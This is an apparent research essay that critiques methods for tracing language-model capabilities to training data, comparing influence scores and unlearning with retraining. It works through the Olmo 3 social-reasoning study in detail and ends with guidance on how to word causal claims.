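| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.5 | 11.0 to 12.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 17.0 | 6.2 to 10.0 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE, middle school) | 40.4 | 28.8 to 32.2 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 48.5 | 44.6 to 46.9 |
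| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 74.0 | 73.4 to 73.8 |

Reading comprehension fell by 8 to 12 points, with little difference between the algorithms unlearned. A model trained without solutions to binary search problems would be unlikely to read school texts that much worse, so the unlearning procedure more likely damages the model more generally.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the damage from unlearning different slices. Unlearning economics, quantitative finance or statistics papers harmed the same benchmarks to similar degrees, with correlations above 0.95, and they conclude that such slices can partly replace each other in training. But two slices would also produce similar patterns if unlearning either one caused the same general damage. To show that the slices can replace each other, a researcher would have to find that removing both does much more harm than removing either alone.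 Zhao and colleagues left training a model from scratch to future work.

#### Comparing the results with retraining

Isonuma and Titov compared unlearning with retraining in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. Their method, UnTrac, unlearns one training dataset at a time by gradient ascent and records how much the loss on a test set rises. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set instead and records how much the loss on each training dataset rises. This takes less compute because it needs only one unlearning run, however many training datasets there are.

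They trained a 125-million-parameter model on eight corpora, including books, news and Wikipedia, then trained it again for the same number of steps, leaving out one corpus at a time. The test sets contained toxic text, gender-biased text and false answers to questions. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the retraining results when all eight corpora were the same size.

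| Method | Toxic text | Biased text | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Gradient similarity | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Influence function | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Unlearning usually did better than the scores, though a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only 18% of the variation. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using the toxic text, so the other two columns are better evidence. With only eight corpora, a single correlation would need to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so Isonuma and Titov averaged the correlations over subsets of each test set to get more stable figures.

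Another experiment tested whether unlearning can separate the effect of a shared task from that of a shared answer format. A 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on four small datasets, which differed in whether they shared the test's task and whether they shared its answer format. Retraining showed that the task mattered much more than the format. UnTrac also scored the same task in another format above a different task in the same format, but the gap was only about half as large as in retraining in one version of the experiment, and a third as large in the other. Unlearning a dataset therefore seems to do some harm to any test that requires answers in the same format.

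Researchers have tried similar methods on image generators. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) unlearns a generated picture to find the training pictures behind it. The paper describes testing the result by deleting the top-ranked training pictures, training a new model from scratch and checking how badly that model reconstructs the generated picture. *GUDA* (2026) compares unlearning a whole class of pictures with retraining without it, on a dataset of ten classes that don't overlap in meaning. The lack of overlap makes the comparison clean but leaves out the hard case, in which the remaining data can replace the removed data.

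#### Unlearning as a test of discovery

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a different use for unlearning, which is to test whether a model can discover a scientific result or only recall it. The researcher picks a known result and makes the model unlearn what Yang calls its forget-closure, which includes every statement and paraphrase of the result, the lemmas leading to it, and any chain of facts from which the model could reconstruct it. The model then has to derive the result again from basic axioms and tools alone. For example, a model might unlearn the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string in a text, and then have to invent an efficient method that passes hidden tests. Yang reports no experiments.

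If the model could still derive the result after unlearning had really removed the text about it, that text would not have been necessary. But the axioms also lead to the result, so the researcher has to decide where the forget-closure ends, and a wider boundary makes success harder. Yang takes failure as evidence that the model depends on stored fragments. This is less convincing, because the unlearning might have damaged the model's ability to write proofs or programs. Yang suggests checking accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, but asking the model to derive other results of similar difficulty would be a better control.

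### Why the top-ranked documents should do damage anyway

Researchers who have ranked documents by influence often want to confirm the ranking by unlearning the top ones. The trouble is that the scores already predict the result. Let q be the gradient of the query loss and g the gradient of the loss on a document in the forget set F. One step of gradient ascent of size η changes the parameters by η times the sum of the document gradients. To a first approximation, the query loss then changes by

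η × (sum over F of q · g)

Each term in the sum is the document's gradient-similarity score. Filling F with the highest-scoring documents therefore maximizes the predicted damage. The derivation uses only the finished model, so the prediction is the same whether or not a model trained without F would have learned the skill from other text.

Isonuma and Titov give this derivation and extend it. If the unlearning step uses Newton's method, which corrects for curvature, the predicted change is the influence function itself. They also cite Schioppa and others, who argued in 2023 that influence functions approximate the effect of fine-tuning on a few examples. Isonuma and Titov use the connection to explain why influence scores do worse than UnTrac, since a single step is a poor substitute for a full unlearning run. Because of the same connection, agreement between influence scores and a short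 unlearning run mainly shows that the scores were calculated correctly and is weak evidence for anything else.

Some unlearning methods use attribution themselves. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), the dominant approach to unlearning with provable guarantees first uses an attribution method to estimate the model that would have resulted from training without the data, then adds noise. Validating attribution scores with an unlearning method that relies on those same scores would be circular.

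#### Where the prediction breaks down

Many methods correct for curvature, so the documents at the top of a ranking may not have the largest plain dot products. In the earlier example with two parameters, documents A and B had corrected scores of 1 and 0.1 but plain dot products of 1 and 10. One step of plain gradient ascent on B would raise the query loss ten times as much as a step on A, even though A ranks higher. The prediction is most reliable when the scoring method and the unlearning optimizer treat curvature the same way.

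A retention term also changes the prediction. With NGDiff, the first-order change in the query loss is η(q · f/‖f‖ − q · r/‖r‖), so training on helpful retain text can offset the damage. However, researchers usually compare the top-ranked documents with a random set, using the same retain text for both. The retention term then cancels out at the first step, and the two runs differ only in how well their forget sets align with the query, which is the property used to rank the documents.

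Over many steps, the gradients change and the first-order prediction gets worse. If u is the total gradient of the forget set and K is the curvature of the query loss, the next term in the expansion is ½η²(u · Ku). Bu and colleagues found that the corresponding terms for their forget and retain losses were positive at most steps. If the same holds for the query, this term raises the query loss even when the forget set is unrelated to the query. Suppose q · u is 0 and u · Ku is 4. A step of size 0.1 then raises the query loss by 0.02, but a step of size 1 raises it by 2. A run with more or larger steps is therefore a less circular test, but some of the extra damage is general and doesn't show where the skill came from.

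In Isonuma and Titov's experiments on toxic text, UnTrac's correlation with retraining was −0.15 when it used plain gradient ascent at a very low step size, close to gradient similarity's −0.12. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step, the correlation was 0.42. A long run with a suitable optimizer can therefore add information that the scores lack.

Finally, the prediction is about loss, but researchers usually report accuracy. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the best wrong answer 0.2, unlearning can lower the right answer's probability to 0.4 and leave accuracy unchanged. A drop in accuracy is therefore a stronger result than a rise in loss, although a small change in probability can be enough to make the model miss questions it barely got right.

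Given these limits, an unlearning test could come out either way. If unlearning the top-ranked documents does no more harm than unlearning random ones, the ranking is probably poor or the unlearning too weak. But if it does more harm, that is only weak evidence that the documents were necessary rather than replaceable. For example, if this result would occur in 90% of cases where the documents are necessary and 80% of cases where they are replaceable, someone who initially gave necessity a 30% chance should raise that to only 33%.

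### Two errors on the A/B corpus

Suppose a researcher unlearns all the type-A documents in the A/B corpus, where 50 documents of either type are enough to teach the skill. The trained model probably doesn't store a separate copy of the skill for each type. If both types trained the same weights, raising the loss on type A damages those weights, and the model's score on the skill can fall to 0. The researcher would wrongly conclude that type A was necessary, when a model trained without it would have learned the skill from type B.

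A retention term could prevent this error if the retain set included type-B documents. But in a corpus of a billion documents, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of the 100 type-B documents. The result of the test can therefore depend on whether the researcher already knew about the substitute and put it in the retain set.

The other error is to treat the unlearned model as if it had never seen the documents. Suppose the researcher unlearns both types and the score falls to 0, as it would after retraining without them. If the model then regains the skill after training on five documents, it isn't equivalent to a model that never saw either type, which would need 50. Unlearning had probably only suppressed the skill, leaving it in the weights. Suppression can also be incomplete. The model might stop predicting the wording of the 200 documents but still pass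 the test, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the documents were unnecessary.

Suppression is common in practice. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests gradient ascent and other common methods with an attack designed to recover hidden information. For knowledge from pretraining, the attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting also depends on the language of the question, often carrying over between closely related languages but much less well to distant languages and other scripts. If a model fails in English but answers correctly in Hindi, it still has the knowledge.

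Whether unlearning has failed depends on its purpose. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that after a model unlearns one text, it can still answer questions about similar texts. That is a defect if the aim is to erase a subject, but it may be the correct result for an attribution test, because a model trained without that one text would still have learned from the similar ones.

### How closely unlearned models match retrained ones

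The most relevant evidence comes from models whose developers planned the comparison before pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models, one trained on a corpus with inserted test passages and the other on the same kind of corpus without them. The second model shows how the first should behave after perfect unlearning. Three unlearning methods moved the largest model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, towards this target, but none reached it. The tests covered memorised text, specifically personal details and passages from little-known books. Matching a retrained model on a general skill may be harder or easier.

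Even a good match in outputs can be superficial. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that a model can appear to have forgotten the data when information about them can still be recovered from its internal representations. It also argues for comparing an unlearned model with a distribution of retrained ones, because the results of retraining vary randomly from run to run.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that some unlearning methods cannot match retraining in general. They fine-tuned copies of the same language model on the same four datasets, changing only where the safety data came in the order. Without the safety data, the order is the same for every copy, so perfect unlearning should make the copies identical, apart from training noise. Instead, the loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by over 20% between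 orders. The amount of forgetting also varied. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability of refusals fell by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last.

They also prove a version of this result for linear regression. Gradient ascent amplifies existing differences between models in the directions that affect the forget set. In the example of the mean, each step of size 0.1 multiplies both the distance from 10 and the gap between any two estimates by 1.1. Two estimates that start 0.1 apart are therefore 0.67 apart after 20 steps. The proof covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, so it doesn't apply to NGDiff or other methods with a retention term.

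The most encouraging result is in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), which uses datamodels to predict the outputs of a retrained model, then trains the existing model to match them. The resulting models' predictions are close in distribution to those of fully retrained models. But fitting datamodels for pretraining takes too much compute. A researcher who had them for a capability could use them to predict the effects of removing data directly, and wouldn't need to unlearn anything.

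### Making the test stronger

The minimum control is a random forget set on the same topic. If unlearning 2,000 influential pages about literature lowers a benchmark score by 5 points, and unlearning 2,000 random ones lowers it by 4, most of the drop comes from unlearning literature pages in general. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used this control with NGDiff on the smaller Olmo 3 and got mixed results across benchmarks. The control rules out topic as an explanation but doesn't remove the circularity, because the influential pages still have higher influence scores than the random ones. It helps to add a forget set chosen without influence scores, such as the pages a specialist would expect to teach the skill.

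Unlearning also has to be equally strong for both forget sets. Using the same number of steps doesn't guarantee this, as Yu and colleagues found with copies of one model. A researcher can instead save several checkpoints during each run and compare accuracy at checkpoints where the loss on each forget set has risen by the same amount. If one set takes many more steps to reach that increase, the extra steps may damage the model generally, so the researcher should also report the loss on unrelated text.

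Unrelated benchmarks can reveal general damage, but one is not enough. In Zhao and colleagues' results for algorithms, accuracy fell by less than a point on HellaSwag but by 8 points or more on reading comprehension. Someone who checked only HellaSwag would have thought the unlearning was precise. The most useful comparison benchmarks have the same format as the target benchmark and similar accuracy before unlearning, so that they are about equally easy to damage.

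Researchers can also unlearn 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the suspected documents. A steady decline in the capability makes it less likely that the effect came from one unusual run. It isn't evidence that the documents are necessary, because each added document also raises the forget set's total influence score. Varying the forget set is more informative when researchers have a specific alternative in mind. If type B documents might substitute for type A, they can compare the effects of unlearning A, unlearning B and unlearning both, keeping the other type in the retain set when they unlearn only one.

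To check for suppression, a researcher can train the unlearned model briefly and see whether the skill returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that text with a similar sentence structure to the forget set restores forgotten material more effectively than text on the same topic, so a test that uses only same-topic text could miss suppressed knowledge. The paper also finds that training a low-rank adapter restores the material faster than training all the parameters. The researcher also needs a baseline for the speed of recovery, ideally a model that never trained on the forget set, such as the ones that O'Brien and others trained on filtered biology data.

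The most informative check is to retrain a small model without each forget set and see whether unlearning that set predicts the result. Some forget sets should be replaceable by other text, because a procedure can do well on distinct corpora and still fail when substitutes remain in the training data. Researchers could test this by planting two kinds of text in a small corpus, either of which is enough to teach the same skill. After unlearning one kind, the model should keep the skill, as a retrained model would. If it loses the skill, the procedure can't show that documents were necessary in a larger model.

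## A worked case: which web pages support social reasoning in OLMo 3

Matlin and colleagues used influence scores and unlearning to find out which web pages support social reasoning in the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters. Their paper appeared in June 2026 as *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* and was revised in August as *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They conclude that social and scientific reasoning draw on different parts of the corpus, and that unlearning gives this conclusion partial causal support. They published enough numbers for readers to check most steps of the argument.

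### Building the map

Matlin and colleagues chose four multiple-choice benchmarks to separate the subject of a test from the skill it requires, either reasoning or knowledge. SocialIQA represents social reasoning, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, represents reasoning in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The social-science and STEM parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic subjects, represent knowledge in the same two areas. Each combination has only one benchmark, so anything peculiar to SocialIQA will look like a property of social reasoning.

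Removing repeated documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix left 1.26 billion. WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers, assigned each web page and PDF among these one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, giving 576 bins, such as health tutorials or news articles about sport. The sample contains 10,000 documents from each bin, or all of them in the 17 bins that had fewer, for a total of 5.68 million.

Next, they used TrackStar to score every sampled document against each benchmark, with the loss on the correct answer as the behaviour measure, and averaged the scores within each bin. They then converted the averages to z-scores, so a bin with a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean of all 576 bins for that benchmark. A z-score of zero therefore means average influence, not zero influence, though the average is probably close to zero because the raw scores are roughly symmetrical around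 zero.

### How much depends on one bin

The most extreme bin on the map is labelled as customer-support pages about literature. The label is misleading, since Matlin and colleagues describe the pages as short questions and answers from book clubs. The corpus contains about 34,000 of these pages, averaging 245 words each. The bin's z-score is +16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.31 for MMLU's social-science questions, −5.75 for its STEM questions and −1.92 for ARC-Challenge.

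SocialIQA also has an unusual profile across all 576 bins. Its correlations with the other three benchmarks are 0.06, 0.22 and 0.09, while those three correlate much more strongly with one another. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a later interactive summary of the study, gives 0.21 instead of 0.22. The June paper gives two ranges for the correlations among the other three benchmarks, 0.53 to 0.86 and 0.76 to 0.86. Only the wider range fits the paper's summary statistic, which puts the average of those three correlations 0.52 above SocialIQA's average.

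One bin accounts for a good deal of this result, based on the figures Matlin and colleagues report, although they say that no single bin drives it. The squares of the 576 z-scores for a benchmark add up to 576. The literature customer-support bin contributes 16², or 256, which is 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's profile. Removing that bin would raise the three correlations to about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.35, so SocialIQA would still be unusual, but much less so.

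The same bin accounts for most of the apparent importance of literature. Averaged over all 24 formats, literature's z-score is 0.91 higher for SocialIQA than for ARC-Challenge, the largest difference in that direction for any topic. The customer-support bin contributes (16.0 + 1.92)/24, or 0.75, of that difference. In the other 23 literature bins, the average difference is only 0.17, below the 0.48 for education and jobs.

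Matlin and colleagues also report that social and STEM benchmarks differ more for reasoning than for knowledge. They base this on the largest topic difference, which is 0.91 for the reasoning pair and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. If the literature customer-support bin were removed and the other z-scores stayed the same, the largest difference for the reasoning pair would be 0.67.

A bin this small is also sensitive to classification errors. WebOrganizer's format classifier averages 91.8% accuracy on its validation set. The corpus has 10.7 million pages of literary creative writing. If the classifier mislabelled one in a thousand of these as customer support, they would make up nearly a third of the bin. Reading a random sample of the bin's pages would be an easy way to find out what they have in common.

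#### SocialIQA and other social tests

The bins ranked second to eighth for SocialIQA are all technical or formal text, including industrial documentation, health documentation and industrial legal notices. Industrial documentation is also the top bin for the other three benchmarks. Half of SocialIQA's top 20 bins are conversational or personal writing, such as forum questions about social life, and the other half are documentation, tutorials and similar text. The map therefore only partly supports the idea that social reasoning comes from stories and conversations.

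Matlin and colleagues also computed scores for other tests of social, moral and conversational understanding. Literature customer support had a positive z-score on all six tests they considered most reliable, with an average of 4.7, so its high score isn't unique to SocialIQA. But it was also the top bin for a set of questions about justice. The model scored 42.6% on those questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the bin's high score there cannot mean that it supports a capability.

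Across 12 sets of questions with social, moral or conversational content, the bins that most consistently scored highly were mostly documentation, legal notices and academic writing. Political documentation averaged a z-score of 3.47 on these sets and 3.57 on the control tests, which include ARC-Challenge and MMLU's STEM questions. Matlin and colleagues therefore call such bins broadly supportive rather than specifically social. By comparison, SocialIQA's profile looks unusual even for a social test, so the map is better evidence about SocialIQA than about social reasoning in general.

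Another check split the questions by whether the model answered them correctly. On SocialIQA, the literature customer-support bin had a z-score of 17.6 for right answers and 4.5 for wrong ones. These scores would probably be closer if the pages only taught the model what kind of answer to give. But the bin's score was also higher for right answers on ARC-Challenge, at −0.8 compared with −6.8 for wrong ones, so the difference isn't specific to social questions. The easier questions may just resemble these pages more.

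### Influence per page and total contribution

The map shows average influence per document. A bin's total influence also depends on how many documents it has, and the largest bin has over 100,000 times as many as the smallest. For a bin of N documents with average influence μ, the simplest estimate of total influence is N × μ.

The table shows how much difference this makes. The last column gives the z-score each bin would need to match the literature customer support bin's total influence on SocialIQA, assuming that a z-score of zero means no influence.

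| Bin | Documents | Share of tokens in the bins | z-score for equal total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature, customer support | 34,000 | 0.0005% | 16 |
| Literature, creative writing | 10.7 million | 2.2% | 0.05 |
| Science and technology, academic writing | 44.4 million | 14.4% | 0.01 |

A z-score of 0.05 would be invisible on a map whose colours run from −2.5 to 2.5, so a reader could miss a contribution from literary fiction larger than that of the top bin.

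Matlin and colleagues made a version of this calculation, weighting each bin by its number of tokens. Literature customer support no longer ranked first, and the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from bigger bins of technical text and tutorials. These totals are rough, because summing TrackStar's normalised scores doesn't give the effect of removing a bin. The number of unique documents also ignores repetition. The average document appears about three times in Olmo 3's mix, and its developers repeated high-quality documents more often.

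The equal samples were still sensible for some purposes. In a proportional sample of the same size, 426 of the 576 bins would have had fewer than 10,000 documents, and the averages for the smallest would have been very noisy. A developer deciding which kind of page to add needs to know the influence per page, but tracing where the model's social reasoning came from also requires the total influence.

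The bins also leave out the collections of code, mathematical text, Wikipedia articles and arXiv papers, which make up about 13% of the unique documents and about a tenth of the pretraining mix. A STEM benchmark could plausibly depend on any of these, so the high scores of industrial documentation on ARC-Challenge and MMLU's STEM questions show only that it ranks highly among web pages and PDFs. The missing collections may matter less for SocialIQA, but this map can't show whether they do.

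### The unlearning test

For each topic and benchmark, Matlin and colleagues took the 200 documents with the highest influence on that benchmark and made the base model unlearn them with NGDiff and a rank-8 adapter. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from unlearning random documents on the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, they had 72 comparisons per benchmark.

The last column of the table gives the median extra drop in accuracy from unlearning the influential documents, with a 95% confidence interval. The third column comes from a separate experiment in which the model unlearned 2,000 documents about education and jobs, the topic whose unlearning did the most damage on average. The accuracies in that column are calculated from the reported drops.

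| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After unlearning education and jobs | Extra drop from influential documents, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 77.6% | 1.60 (1.3 to 2.2) |
| MMLU social sciences | 75.2% | 72.6% | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.42) |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 58.7% | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.55) |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | 82.4% | −0.26 (−0.43 to −0.09) |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect in the expected direction. Its reported p-value is about 0.00001, but that calculation treats all 72 comparisons as independent, although each topic appears three times. When Matlin and colleagues averaged the three seeds for each topic before testing, the p-value was 0.022. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the smaller p-value suggests.

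Unlearning high-scoring documents should do more damage than unlearning random ones, so the other three results are more surprising than the one for SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less harm than unlearning random ones. Either the scores for that benchmark are poor or the unlearning procedure doesn't act on what the scores measure. SocialIQA is therefore an outlier on the map only by comparison with the profiles of the other three benchmarks, which have little or no support from unlearning.

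One possible reason is that the scores came partly from a different model than the one tested. Matlin and colleagues took the query gradients from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 because it handled the benchmark prompts more reliably, but they used the base model for the document gradients and the unlearning. The scores also covered most of the network's weight matrices, including the multilayer perceptrons, while the unlearning adapter changed only the attention parameters. These differences make the SocialIQA result less circular, but they make failures on the other benchmarks harder to interpret.

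#### A test of documents within topics

The test compares documents within each topic, so a positive result doesn't show that any topic matters more than another. Suppose literature and transport are equally useful for social reasoning, but some pages in each are more useful than others. Unlearning the top pages in both would still do more damage than unlearning random ones.

The unlearning results give no reason to single out literature. Matlin and colleagues measured selectivity, the damage to the intended benchmark divided by the average damage to the other three. For SocialIQA, selectivity was 8.6 when the model unlearned the most influential literature pages, 11.6 when it unlearned random literature pages, and 14.4 when it unlearned the most influential pages regardless of topic. So neither restricting the set to literature nor ranking the literature pages by influence made the damage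 more specific to SocialIQA. These ratios are unstable, however, because small changes in the other benchmarks can greatly change the denominator.

Unlearning whole topics also cannot test a claim about one topic in one format. In the experiment with 2,000 documents per topic, Matlin and colleagues used only documents of at least 512 tokens. The average literature customer-support page has 245 words, so this rule would have excluded most of the bin that stands out on the map. If they used the same rule in the test with 200 documents, that test also excluded most of the bin.

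The random documents match the influential ones in topic but not in format. HCAI-Lab describes the random sets as samples from the full corpus, where customer-support pages about literature are extremely rare. The influential sets come from the working sample, where every format is equally common. An influential set about social life could therefore contain mostly forum questions, while the matching random set contains mostly blog posts. The extra damage might come from unlearning the question-and-answer format. Drawing the random documents from the same bins as the influential ones would have controlled for this.

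The sizes of the sets are also uncertain. The June paper says each random set was the same size as the influential one, while HCAI-Lab says the model unlearned 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. If the second account is right, the smaller set could do more damage simply because the model trained against each document more often. Each update used 160 documents, so a run would go through a set of 200 five times as often as a set of 1,000. HCAI-Lab instead treats the larger control as making the result more impressive.

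#### How easily SocialIQA scores fall

In another experiment, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 0.29 points, while accuracy on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell by 1.84 points, about six times as much.

This suggests that SocialIQA is particularly easy to damage with this procedure. The random controls partly account for this, since they go through the same procedure. But if unlearning were stronger for the influential sets, the difference would show up most clearly on the most fragile benchmark. A better control would test whether unlearning the documents most influential on SocialIQA damages SocialIQA more than unlearning those most influential on ARC-Challenge, within the same bins.

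The effect is also too small to show that the model lost a capability. SocialIQA questions have three options, so guessing would give 33%, and the model began 47 points above that. An extra drop of 1.6 points is about 3% of this margin. Even after unlearning 2,000 documents about education and jobs, the model answered nearly 78% of the questions correctly. It would be strange to set the threshold for social reasoning between 78% and 80%, so these drops don't mean the model stopped being capable of it.

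### Another benchmark and two more models

Matlin and colleagues found a much larger effect on ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. They made the model unlearn pages about social life, such as family and relationships, and tested it on questions about hints, faux pas and strange stories. On their main measure, accuracy fell 12 points more than in a control run, and on another measure it fell 24 points more. Unlearning science and technology pages barely changed accuracy on these questions. Unlearning the social-life pages did not affect accuracy on questions about simple false beliefs.

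This is better evidence that a particular topic matters, because the effect is large and fairly specific. But the influence scores didn't predict it. Social life had the largest effect of the 24 topics, yet it ranked in the middle for influence on ToMBench, and the rank correlation across topics between influence and damage from unlearning was about zero. The result supports unlearning as a way to find important topics more than the attribution map. It also comes from only three kinds of question and three seeds, and the base model's scores on some parts of ToMBench left little room for change.

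The August version adds two other models with public training data, Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline, each with about 7 billion parameters. Matlin and colleagues report in its abstract that documents with high scores also did selective damage in both of these models, but that the kinds of page with high scores differed for each combination of model and corpus.

Replicating the damage is less informative, because influence scores and unlearning are mathematically connected in the same way in every model. The difference between the maps is more interesting, because it might mean that models learn social reasoning from whatever suitable text their corpus contains, in which case no particular kind of page is likely to be necessary. It might also reflect differences in training or noise in the scores. Researchers could separate these explanations by mapping two models trained on the same corpus with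 different seeds. If those maps also differed, the corpus wouldn't be the main reason.

### An experiment that would test necessity

The study shows that making the base model unlearn the documents TrackStar ranks highest for SocialIQA does slightly more damage than making it unlearn random documents on the same topics. It also suggests that some conversational writing has an unusually large influence per page on SocialIQA. Neither finding shows what Olmo 3 would have learned without that writing.

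To find out, researchers would have to delete kinds of text and train new models from scratch. Deleting only the literature customer-support pages would almost certainly make no measurable difference, since they are about one in 30,000 of the documents in the bins. A more useful experiment would treat conversational text and documentation as possible substitutes, because both rank highly for SocialIQA. It would compare five corpora:

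- the full corpus
- the corpus without conversational and personal formats, such as forums, customer support, blogs and fiction
- the corpus without documentation and similar formal text
- the corpus without either group
- the corpus without a random set of other pages that matches the conversational group in topic and total length.

The researchers should train every model on the same number of tokens and fix a threshold in advance, such as halfway between the chance score and the full-corpus score. If the score falls below the threshold only when both groups are missing, either group can replace the other, like types A and B in the A/B corpus. If it falls below the threshold only when conversational text is missing, and not in the matched control, that text is necessary for the capability in this corpus. The researchers should also test the models on ToMBench and a version of SocialIQA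 with open questions, to check that the result doesn't depend on a single test or format.

This wouldn't require a model as large as Olmo 3. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes roughly 420 hours on one H200, the type of GPU used for the unlearning runs, if the GPU runs at 40% of its peak speed. Training with three seeds on each of the five corpora would take about 6,300 GPU-hours, close to the 6,000 that Matlin and colleagues spent on unlearning. The researchers would first need to check that a model of this size does well enough on SocialIQA for a loss of capability to be detectable.

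## Wording the claim

Until someone runs such an experiment, nobody knows whether Olmo 3's social reasoning came from conversational writing. Researchers still have to describe their weaker results, and even a slight overstatement can mislead a developer who is deciding what to filter. The table gives six sentences, roughly in order of how much evidence they require, with a common overstatement of each.

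| Sentence | Evidence it requires | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| This text resembles the test items. | A stated measure of similarity, such as shared words | The model learned the skill from this text. |
| This text has high estimated influence on the test loss. | Scores from a named method on a named model | This text caused the skill. |
| These scores predict removal effects in this setting. | Retraining after many deletions, with predicted and measured effects in a similar order | The scores show which text the model needs. |
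| Removing this text lowers accuracy by x points. | Several training runs with the text, without it, and without a matched control | The model can't do the task without this text. |
| This text is necessary, given the rest of this corpus and this procedure. | Average accuracy above a preset threshold with the text and below it without the text | No model can learn the skill without this text. |
| This text is sufficient when added to this base. | Average accuracy below a preset threshold on the base alone and above it with the text added | The full model got the skill from this text. |

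The same training runs can justify the sentence about lower accuracy without justifying the one about necessity, because necessity also depends on the threshold.

Claims about unlearning need different wording because unlearning changes a finished model instead of training a new one. An accurate claim would be "Making the model unlearn this text lowered accuracy by x points more than making it unlearn the control." People often describe unlearning as deleting the data. Ai2, for example, introduced Matlin and colleagues' experiment as a test of whether the model would get worse if they deleted the data, before explaining that they had the model unlearn it.

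### Three levels of causal evidence

Researchers who study the inside of language models have a similar problem with wording. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose matching each claim to one of Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question:

- Association: do two things tend to occur together?
- Intervention: what happens, on average, when someone changes one of them?
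- Counterfactual: what would have happened in this particular case if someone had changed it?

Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activity in one layer predicts refusals, a researcher can claim that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim an effect on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might be able to produce the same behaviour. Claiming that a change would have made the model refuse one particular request requires further assumptions, because that claim is counterfactual.

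Claims about training data fall into the same levels. The finding that models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training data is an association. Training models with and without some text is an intervention. "This model can add because it read these pages" is a counterfactual claim about one model, and retraining can give only a range for the probability that it is true.

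Joshi and colleagues define necessity for a single input, so they treat it as counterfactual. But a claim that some text is necessary for a training procedure, on average over many runs, is about an intervention, so retraining can test it directly.

Influence scores are harder to classify, because they estimate the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between an estimand, the quantity that would answer a question, and an estimator, the procedure that approximates it. An influence score has a causal estimand, but its estimator involves no intervention. Matlin and colleagues call their scores "associational", which avoids overstating the evidence but obscures what the scores are supposed to estimate. "Estimated influence" is better because it names a causal quantity and makes clear that nobody has measured it directly.

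In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", to which they assigned levels. It doesn't mean that half of the findings were wrong, or that the researchers meant the stronger reading. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field.

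### What the usual verbs imply

"Supports" can refer to at least two kinds of evidence. In their paper, Matlin and colleagues call a category of text "supportive" if it has a positive z-score. On their project website, they also write that unlearning shows that a region of the corpus "materially supports" a benchmark. A reader can't tell from the verb alone whether the researchers compared gradients or changed a model. They do explain that the opposite term, "suppressive", means that gradients point the other way, not that the text is harmful.

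A language model has only its parameters when it answers, so "draws on" and "relies on" are misleading if they suggest that it consults documents. "Relies on" also suggests that the model would fail without the text, which is a claim of necessity. Ruis and colleagues write that their models rely less on individual documents for reasoning than for facts. They measured the average influence of a document, divided by the amount of information in the model's answer. This was usually lower for reasoning questions, which could mean that many documents each contribute a little. It doesn't show how badly the model would do without all of them.

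"Drives" suggests a main cause, and "is responsible for" suggests that the text accounts for nearly all of the behaviour. Retraining can justify such strong wording. For example, a writer can fairly say that the examples Li and colleagues planted were responsible for the model's wrong answers, because nearly all of those answers disappeared when the model was retrained without the examples.

Saying that a skill "comes from" a source implies that the model would not have the skill without that source. This was true of the synthetic arithmetic in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but it is still a guess for Olmo 3's social reasoning.

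Even the word "influential" is ambiguous. Schoenegger and Roth point out that the "most influential" examples can be those with the largest scores regardless of sign, while the most helpful examples are those with the largest scores in the helpful direction. A list of influential documents could therefore include many that made the model worse at the task.

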